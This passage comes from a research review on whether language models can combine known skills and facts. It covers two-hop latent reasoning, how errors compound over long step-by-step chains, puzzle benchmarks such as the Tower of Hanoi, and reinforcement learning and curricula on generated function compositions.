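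This makes the third premise of the counting argument precise, since a learner that relies only on swaps can be right outside its coverage only by luck. Language models may not have the same limit, because Chang and colleagues deliberately removed regularities that real questions have. In their task the two steps used different tables, whereas a real fact, such as who Ann's teacher is, can be used at any step in a chain. A learner that recognizes this can go beyond its substitution coverage.

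### Easy to represent and hard to learn

A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied chains of k links, each of which applies two rearrangements of N items. The prompt supplies one rearrangement, and the model has to learn the other from its training data. They showed that a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the whole chain. The first layer computes each link, the second joins neighboring links into pairs, the third joins the pairs into fours, and so on, so 16 links take five layers. This takes fewer layers than the one-by-one lookups in Yao and colleagues' networks, but it requires longer vectors for longer chains.

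Learning the chain is much harder. If even one of the hidden rearrangements is completely wrong, the final answer is right only by chance. Improving the guess about one link therefore doesn't help until the guesses about the others are also roughly right. Wang and colleagues proved that a broad class of learners, including a good model of how neural networks train, needs either data or computation that grows exponentially with k when trained only on full-length chains.

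The examples contain enough information. Eight hidden rearrangements of ten items take only about 175 bits to describe, so by the earlier formula for compact rules, about 12,500 examples would bring the error down to 1% for a learner that could check every candidate. But there are about 3×10^52 candidates, and a learner can tell almost nothing from the examples about which ones are close to correct.

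Adding shorter chains to the training data solves this problem, at least in theory. The learner can then get single links right first, use them to learn pairs, and continue from there. Wang and colleagues proved that the data and computation required then grow only polynomially with k, whether the short chains come first or are mixed with the longer ones. Their proof is about a simplified transformer and may be too optimistic about mixing, since Yao and colleagues' networks benefited greatly only when the easier questions came first. Both results suggest that a failure can persist with any practical amount of one kind of data and yet disappear when the data is chosen differently.

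Long chains are not always hard, however. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026), networks memorized the links of a large star-shaped map, with many separate arms leading out from a center. They then had to name the first stop on the way from the center to the tip of a given arm. Tracing the route back link by link takes up to ten lookups. After practice on 75% of the arms, networks got up to 100% of the others right, on maps with up to 50,000 points, even though the usual view is that such a procedure is very hard to find by training.

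The networks had placed the points of each arm close together in their internal space. They could therefore answer in one step instead of ten, by finding the center's neighbor that was nearest to the tip. Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not fully explain why training produces this arrangement when simply storing the links is easier. Their evidence comes only from artificial graphs, and the random relations in Yao and colleagues' world presumably contain little structure of this kind to discover. Still, the result means that the number of hops in a question does not reliably predict how hard it is to learn.

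### From the compositionality gap to tests without shortcuts

Researchers have studied the same failure in large language models since 2022, when Press and colleagues named it the compositionality gap. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) defines the gap as the fraction of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both parts. Press and colleagues found a substantial gap in several models.

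The gap is hard to measure accurately because a model can get a two-hop question right without joining any facts. If web pages often mention Scarlett Johansson and the United States together, the model may just associate one with the other. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) found that for 85% of the questions Press and colleagues had used, the starting point and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a public training corpus.

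Yang and colleagues wrote 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They tested 41 models, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts needed to answer and could not have guessed the answer from the wording. The best single-pass results were 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, it scored 92.8%.

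The low average combines very different results for different types of question. When the link between the two facts was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, both models got more than 80% right. When the link was a year, they got about 6% right, and about 96% of the questions in the collection were of this kind. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well with countries because their training text often combines facts about countries. If so, these models can join two facts in a single pass, but only when their training text has combined facts of that kind often enough.

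Balesni and colleagues ruled out shortcuts in another way, by training GPT-4o and three smaller models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included two-hop questions and answers about 450 other couples. The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately.

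Small changes to the setup produced very different results. Models did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded about 20% of the time when one fact was invented and the other was real, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language and the creator of that language. The models knew only about 65% of the real facts, so the 20% figure understates how often they could join two facts they knew. Balesni and colleagues concluded that models can join facts they learned separately, and that a failure on freshly taught facts is weak evidence about what pre-training can achieve.

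*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. The researchers trained small eight-layer transformers on 40,000 random facts and many two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared on their own. The networks learned to answer new questions when the second fact was among the 95%, but accuracy stayed near chance when it came from the other 5%.

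Zhang and colleagues traced this to where the lookups happen. When a network learns a fact by itself, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a two-hop question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers have to look up the second, which they have never practiced. When the researchers made the network run the same four layers twice, both lookups could use the same stored knowledge. Accuracy rose to 97% for questions in which only the second fact was unpracticed and 84% for those in which both were. A version based on the Llama design reached 83% and 54%.

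The network needed training examples that used each fact as a second step, not examples of every pair of facts. This artificial world has 40,000 facts but 800,000 two-hop questions, so the data problem is smaller than the counting argument suggests, at least for two hops.

### Newer large models

The most recent test of large models, *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026), gave open models questions built from chains of real facts in Wikidata, a public database, with written reasoning turned off. It included a chain only if the model could answer every link separately. When models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families had to rely on memory, they got 37–64% of two-hop questions right and at most 12% of four-hop questions.

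This decline looks steeper than independent mistakes would produce. If a model that joins one pair of facts 64% of the time had the same chance at each further link, it would get 26% of four-hop questions right, more than twice the best actual score. This comparison is rough, because the longer chains may involve harder facts.

The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts, even with invented names and 16 other chains as distractions. They got every two-hop question right and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. But Kimi, the best of them, got 81% right with four hops, 58% with five and 29% with six. When the prompt used real names, so the models could also use memory, they got between 36% and 71% of the six-hop questions right.

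However, facts in the prompt are not always easy to combine. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points. The three models could name a direct neighbor of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. The other 12 models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

We can't measure progress since 2024 by comparing the 37–64% with the 8% that Yang and colleagues reported. The two tests use different kinds of links. Detkov and colleagues also did not search training text for documents that mention both the start and the end of a chain, so some of the correct answers from memory may come from shortcuts. Their test leaves out the leading closed models, which may do better.

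### Data, size or training method

Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, shows that a model may learn little single-pass reasoning from ordinary text. In the test, the prompt gives three people's birth years and matches each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. After pre-training on a trillion tokens of high-quality web text, transformers with 8 billion parameters got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters scored within five percentage points of guessing. All of them could find a birth year that was stated directly in the prompt.

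Detkov and colleagues' three main models never failed on two-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt, so something about how such models are developed clearly helps. They are much larger than Allen-Zhu's models and had more training text and further stages of training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences mattered.

Experiments that change one factor at a time suggest that larger models are not the main solution. Model size made little or no difference to how much data was needed in experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues. In Yang and colleagues' tests of single-pass answers, GPT-4o scored only 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and the larger of two Gemini models led by 2.4 points. Size helped somewhat in Allen-Zhu's runs, where only the largest transformers did better than guessing on the same text.

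The evidence for training on examples of the task itself is stronger. In earlier work that Allen-Zhu describes, a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at an artificial task of following several links, because its training data contained many examples of that task. Its design also included a lightweight addition that mixes information between neighboring words, but models trained on web text still failed with the same addition. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends putting multi-hop examples into pre-training data well before the first trillion tokens, because a finished model may be hard to teach. All 64 models in the study trained on the same web text without such examples, so the recommendation still needs a direct test at that scale.

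## Long chains of written steps

A model that writes out its steps can replace one rare combination with a series of common ones. There are 8.1 billion multiplication problems with two five-digit numbers, and training text can't contain a worked answer for most of them. But long multiplication breaks each problem into one-digit products, carries and additions. The one-digit multiplication table has only 100 entries, and a model has seen all of them many times. In the small networks described earlier, writing out steps also made the required training data grow more slowly with problem size.

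Writing out the steps creates a new problem, because the model has to get every one right. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 one-digit products plus the additions, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. So the model may fail even if it has seen every step before, because a long chain gives it many chances to make a mistake.

### How success shrinks with length

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, that probability is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, and on one slide he called models that write one token at a time "doomed".

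Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Setting p^n equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest chain that a model can finish at that rate:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps for a 50% chance of finishing | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
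| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete chains about ten times as long. So progress can look slow on short questions while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows quickly.

The formula is less encouraging if the goal is reliability on every combination. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes it in terms of the error rate ε and shows that the probability of success over N steps is at most e^(−εN). Unless ε is exactly zero, this probability approaches zero as the chain gets longer.

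The same multiplication applies when one answer has to meet several conditions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), each added instruction multiplied the success rate by between 0.721 and 0.977, depending on the model. With a 90% success rate, most models could follow only one or two instructions at once, and the best, GPT-5.5, could follow about six.

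### Errors that feed later errors

Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when they answered without writing out steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% on every turn, that chance would have been 86%.

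Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more new mistakes as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, and larger models were affected at least as much.

Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not have this problem. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

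Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that p^n also fits badly within a single long answer. They suppose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention add up, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, the success rate on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where r is a small noise rate. With r = 0.0001, the success rate is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and the rate at length 100 were still 63%, it would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200.

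Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops faster, which can look as if the model has suddenly lost an ability. The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks, three models and 200,000 prompts, but it failed completely in one case.

### *Faith and Fate* and multiplication since 2023

The best-known evidence against long chains comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing non-adjacent numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

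More data of the same kind didn't fix this. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering most of the possible ones up to a certain size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practiced but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions gave the same result. The researchers also spent $50,000 extending the training to 60 passes through the data, in case the model learned the rule late, as had happened with modular arithmetic, but it didn't.

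"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) proposed two explanations for why language models fail at long multi-step problems: the models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the procedure, and early errors spread through the later steps. As evidence of matching, the paper reported that models often got the first and last digits of a product right, which they can do from the first and last digits of the two numbers without carrying out the whole multiplication.

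Models have since become much better at multiplication. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers get more than 90% of three-digit products right without writing any steps, but five-digit products still require written steps.

It is less clear whether the models now follow the procedure. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that as models in the Qwen2.5 family get larger, more of their wrong products are off by exactly 10, 20 or another multiple of ten up to 100, such as 1006 instead of 986 for 34 × 29. This is weak evidence of a change in method. A person might make the same slip in long multiplication, but Dziri and colleagues also expected matching to produce answers of about the right size with the right last digit.

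Raju and Netrapalli reject the idea that such failures show that models can't combine steps. In one of their tasks, a model starts with a number, multiplies it by a second number and adds a third, then repeats this many times with new numbers. All three models' accuracy fit the noise formula well. This supports accumulating errors over matching as the explanation, at least for models that write out their reasoning.

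### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple report that Quanta Magazine mentioned alongside the Olympiad medals, tested thinking models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

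On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat thinking models. Thinking helped at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero for both. Near that point, the thinking models began to write less, though they were well within their output limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle made no real difference.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tests were flawed:

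- Long solutions approach the limit on how much a model can write, and some models announced that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had counted failure on those puzzles against the models.
- Several models did very well with 15 disks when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, although the number of trials was small.

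The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles. They pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, where the solution takes 11 moves. The output limit explains much less, because Lawsen estimated that there was room for 12 or 13 disks and most models failed before nine. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 of the 1,023 moves required. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that standard solution programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence that a model can follow the steps.

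A constant error rate per move could explain the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which would square the chance of solving the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. Squaring that gives 3.3% for nine disks, and squaring again gives 0.1% for ten.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out, because they began correctly and kept going for many moves. That would also explain why giving them the method didn't help. But a constant error rate per move can't explain the failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 on the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks even though it got past move 100 with ten.

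In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they removed the pressure on output length by asking for only a fixed number of moves at a time, but the model still failed at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when each step requires a choice.

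### A million steps without an error

A few months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended thinking. Each call to the model produced one move and the resulting position. The prompt contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so it never included a long record of the model's own work.

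The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single attempt is right with probability p and all wrong attempts agree with each other, which is the worst case, then a lead of k votes picks the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move falls to about 1 in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the million moves without an error. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. Even with an error rate of 1 in 100, a lead of four votes gives a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks stay affordable, but the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves requested in each call.

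The calculation assumes that repeated attempts fail independently, which was not quite true. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding responses that were too long or in the wrong format, which tended to be signs of confused reasoning.

This result shows that p^n is not a fixed limit when something checks each step. It doesn't show that a model can find the steps, because people supplied the strategy and decided how to split the task. In most real work, it is also harder to tell whether two answers to a step agree.

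Thinking models can carry out many steps without such help. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one error per 10,000 steps. However, the numbers can be added in any order, so this task is easier than a chain in which each step depends on the last.

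### Problem size and model size

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how far larger models get. They gave five thinking models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given place in a list. Each problem had a size n between 2 and 500. They fitted the success rate with the curve

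success = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

The floor is the success rate that remains on very large problems, such as 50% from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The decay scale ν sets how quickly success falls toward that floor. For addition, ν was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Each extra number in the list therefore reduced the smallest model's remaining success above the floor by about 3.7%, and the largest model's by about 0.3%.

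The decay scale grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it handle lists about 1.6 times as long, and doubling the length takes 2.7 times the parameters. Growth was also less than proportional on the other three tasks. Larger models didn't reach correct answers in noticeably fewer tokens.

Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns from size, but they had at most four models per family and chose not to fit a law to them. Laber and colleagues' exponent isn't universal either. Their models all learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 but started from different base models, so more than size varied. The study also didn't vary the amount of training data, so it can't show whether more data would have raised the decay scale at a given size.

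### Several tasks in one prompt

Models sometimes fail because they stop thinking too soon. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* gives this as the cause of the errors models make when one prompt contains several unrelated tasks. With k tasks in the prompt, a model typically spent about k^(−0.54) times as many thinking tokens on each task as it did when the task was alone. With ten tasks, each got about 29% of its usual thinking tokens, although most responses used less than a quarter of the available space.

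Reasoning shrank by about the same proportion on all the tasks, but those that normally needed long reasoning could less easily do without it and failed more often. On difficult science questions that Claude Opus 5 had reliably answered one at a time, its accuracy fell by about seven percentage points when it had to answer ten together. When the researchers forcibly cut the reasoning short, accuracy fell in a similar pattern, which supports their explanation.

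Each model failed mostly on the same tasks regardless of group size, so the researchers could put tasks that rarely failed into larger groups and those that often failed into smaller ones. This cut token use by about 43% on average without reducing accuracy. The models already had the skills and needed no new training data.

### How long a task agents can finish

Puzzles and sums are very different from ordinary work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, covers more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR timed human experts on most of the tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance that the model succeeds.

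GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May. METR (2026) reported in January that the newest models now failed few of its tasks, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the horizons of today's best models are unknown.

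Errors on long tasks clearly don't occur at a constant rate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Failure on this kind of work depends much more on what a particular task requires than on bad luck. With a constant error rate, a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability would shrink to about 10 minutes at 99%, but METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon because doing so would take many more short tasks.

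### Data or thinking time

Running the same model with and without thinking separates the effect of written steps from the effect of training data, because the training data is identical. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) made this comparison for multiplication, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Little or no thinking | Maximum thinking |
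|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

Thinking time accounts for the whole difference within each row, but not for the differences between rows, since Gemini 2.5 Pro started ahead of GPT-5 and gained far less. A model also has to learn how to use the time. More computation alone isn't enough, because Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over many complete answers barely lengthened the chains.

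*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems, only 10% or 25% of which included worked steps. After this stage, the models' most likely answers were almost always wrong. But in some runs, when the models produced varied answers, the share they got right was close to the share of worked examples, presumably because they were right whenever they happened to write out the steps. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% by training the models to always use the procedure they had learned from the worked examples.

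Some models now get more than 90% of three-digit products right without writing any steps, so some of the progress since *Faith and Fate* didn't come from thinking time. It must have come from the models' training data, their size or the way developers trained them, but we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed.

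## Training on generated combinations

A developer who has a list of skills and a way to check answers can write a program that produces new combinations on demand, so the training data isn't limited to the fixed stock of text used in the counting argument. The model attempts each combination, the program checks the answer, and the model learns from the result. With 25 functions, for example, a few lines of code can produce any of the 9.8 million chains of five.

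Generated training data can't cover every combination, since there are 95 trillion chains of ten. Training on some combinations is valuable only if it makes a model better at the rest.

### One round of practice

Suppose a model knows what two functions do to a string of letters. Function g doubles the last letter and function f reverses the string. The model has rarely combined them. One round of reinforcement learning, slightly simplified, goes like this:

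1. A program picks the functions and a string at random and produces the problem f(g(cat)). It runs the functions to get the right answer, "ttac".
2. The model makes 16 attempts. In 13 it applies only f and answers "tac". In one it applies the functions in the wrong order and answers "tacc". In two it writes "catt" and then "ttac".
3. The program gives each right answer one point and each wrong answer nothing, so the average score is 2/16, or 0.125.
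4. The learning algorithm compares each attempt with the average. The two right attempts are 0.875 above it and the others are 0.125 below it. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the right attempts more probable and the steps in the others less probable.

The model never sees a demonstration of how to combine the functions. The next problem uses different functions, so remembering "ttac" doesn't help, but working from the innermost function outward does. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which scores attempts against a group average in this way.

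A simpler alternative, rejection fine-tuning, keeps only the model's correct attempts and trains it to predict their text, much as in pre-training. The model learns nothing from its wrong attempts.

### From f and g to f(g(x))

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of practice teaches composition. They gave 25 string functions meaningless names, such as func_16, and taught them one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. They then split the functions into two groups. The model practiced combining functions from one group, and they tested it only on combinations of functions from the other, which it knew but had never practiced combining.

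| Practice | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, so failure to learn the functions can't explain the failures in the top row. Training on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to 15%.

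The model had learned something general about combining functions, but it was far from reliable. If its errors were independent, 64% on pairs would imply 80% on each function and 51% on three-function problems, almost twice its actual score on those problems. Before training on pairs, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the composition entirely, for example by analyzing only one function. After training, none did, and the most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

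Some of the benefit carried over to Countdown, a task in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught the model the basic Countdown skills but gave it reinforcement learning only on strings. Its accuracy on problems with three numbers was 35%, compared with 17% without the string practice. A model that had practiced combining string functions but not learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. So developers may not need to generate practice in every domain, as long as the model already has the basic skills it requires.

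The approach that worked on artificial string functions also works on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a quantity in the next. On three-part problems, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 74% after training on two-part problems, compared with 46% after training on the original problems. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 78%, compared with 58%.

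### Why practicing the parts is not enough

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 of the same string functions and added ten routing patterns that determine which earlier results each step uses. They first trained a language model to imitate worked solutions to three-step problems. The model then scored 4.8% on four-step combinations it had never seen. Reinforcement learning on single modules raised its score to 14.8%, while the same amount of practice on three-step combinations raised it to 42.6%.

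They then removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning stage. Putting these functions back as single-step problems improved accuracy on longer combinations only a little, but training on combinations that contained them largely restored it.

Accuracy also depended on the earlier imitation stage. When that stage left out four functions, accuracy on unseen three-step combinations after reinforcement learning was 36%, compared with 55% when it included them all. Reinforcement learning covered every function in both cases. Results were best when the worked solutions in the imitation stage covered every function and reinforcement learning used combinations that those solutions had not included.

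*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tasks involved operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on single operations helped little with sequences of operations, but training on sequences helped with both. The models trained on problems of size 5 to 10 and were tested on problems up to size 30.

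The gap was widest when a calculation split into branches whose results the model had to merge. Even models trained on such problems did much worse as the problems got larger. Training on combinations also helped only modestly when a task needed a new skill.

He and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that long tasks lead to situations that single-step practice rarely includes. Suppose one situation makes up 0.1% of the practice problems but comes up in every long task. A model that fails only in that situation gets 99.9% of its practice problems right and every long task wrong. More generally, they prove that

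chance of failing a long task ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate in single-step practice. C compares how often a situation occurs over a whole long task with how often it occurs in practice, for whichever situation has the largest ratio. In the example, C is at least 1,000 and ε is 0.001, so the formula guarantees nothing. If the practice matches the long tasks perfectly, C equals the number of steps.

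### Why full-length practice fails and a curriculum helps

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all score the same as the average, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. This happens almost every time on long problems. If a model gets each block of five steps right half the time, it solves a 100-step problem, which has 20 blocks, about once in a million attempts, and a 200-step problem about once in a trillion.

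A curriculum, which starts with short problems and builds up to long ones, can avoid this exponential cost. Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, proved this for a simplified kind of calculation. With the numbers above, the idea is roughly as follows:

1. Split the problem into its 20 blocks and practice on those. If a checker can judge the result of each block, the model needs about two attempts per block, or 40 in total, to get every block right once.
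2. Keep training until the model gets only 1.25% of blocks wrong. The method in the proof trains several models, each concentrating on problems that the earlier ones got wrong, and lets them vote.
3. Join the blocks. Twenty blocks with a 1.25% error rate give a wrong final answer at most 25% of the time.
4. Practice on the full problem, which the model now solves often enough to learn from.

The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the problem's length, and the model needs only some initial ability on short blocks. This fits the earlier result that networks learned four-hop questions from far less data when they were trained on shorter ones first.

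The proof assumes that every step follows the same fixed rule and depends only on the current state and the next input, as in keeping a running total. It also assumes that the checker can verify intermediate results. Many real problems come with only a final answer to check against and no marked boundaries between blocks.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Compositional Self-Improvement*. They taught a small transformer to apply one or two string functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of five. Even with twice the original budget, it never produced a correct answer and so earned no reward.

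They got around this by having the model apply the five functions one at a time and joining its answers into complete solutions. Although only 77% of these solutions were correct, brief training on them let the model get some chains of five right, and reinforcement learning then steadily improved its accuracy. The researchers also tested a 2-billion-parameter language model on Python programs that chain three functions. Reinforcement learning alone reached about 54% accuracy, and adding the extra training stage gave slightly better accuracy with half the compute.

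### When the model writes its own answers

Shin and colleagues also tested how far a model could improve without any outside check on its answers. In each round, the model answered short problems, a fixed rule combined those answers into an answer to a longer problem, and the model trained on the result. A small network that could add numbers of three to seven digits learned to add longer ones reliably this way, as the training problems grew by two digits each round, up to 23 digits.

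The researchers identified three ways in which the method breaks down:

- **The parts are wrong.** One task was to find a route through connected rooms. A network that solved 99.4% of single rooms averaged 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds. One that started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%.
- **The joining rule is wrong.** To add 1160 and 2245, the rule adds 11 and 22 to get 33, adds 60 and 45 to get 105, and writes 33105. Both parts are right, but the correct sum is 3405. Leaving out sums with a carry across the join restored progress.
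- **Some cases never come up.** Another task was to find the longest run of one symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the longest run in either part is four, so the rule answers four. A filter can remove this wrong answer, but then the training data has no runs that cross the join. Accuracy approached zero when such a run was three symbols longer than the longest run in either part.

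Shin and colleagues proved that the share of wrong training answers is at most the error rate from the parts plus the error rate from the rule. This bound doesn't account for missing cases, so a developer could find every training answer correct and still have a model that fails on a whole class of problems. Generated data can therefore have the same gaps in coverage as collected data.

The problem also appeared in a more realistic test, in which the 2-billion-parameter model wrote sequences of computer commands. It learned 119 commands individually, but 30 of them never appeared in its training examples of combined commands. Its accuracy on sequences of two to six commands was 88% when all the commands had appeared in combinations during training, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had.

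### Harder problems, new combinations and new methods

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a mathematics problem can differ from those a model was trained on. It can be a harder version of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after training on an 8-sided one. It can combine skills that the model was trained on separately. Or it can look familiar but need a different method, because the usual one fails or takes far too long.

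Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems per setting often improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on harder versions of those problems. In one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the difficulty used in training and reached 83% on harder puzzles. But on the hardest greatest-common-divisor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after training on all four easier levels.

Accuracy on new combinations typically rose by less than six percentage points, although the separate skills often improved a lot. For example, accuracy on one such skill, solving problems about rotating polygons, rose from 13% to 69%. On problems that needed a new method, accuracy often stayed at zero. In one setting it fell from 70% to 40%, presumably because training had reinforced the wrong approach.

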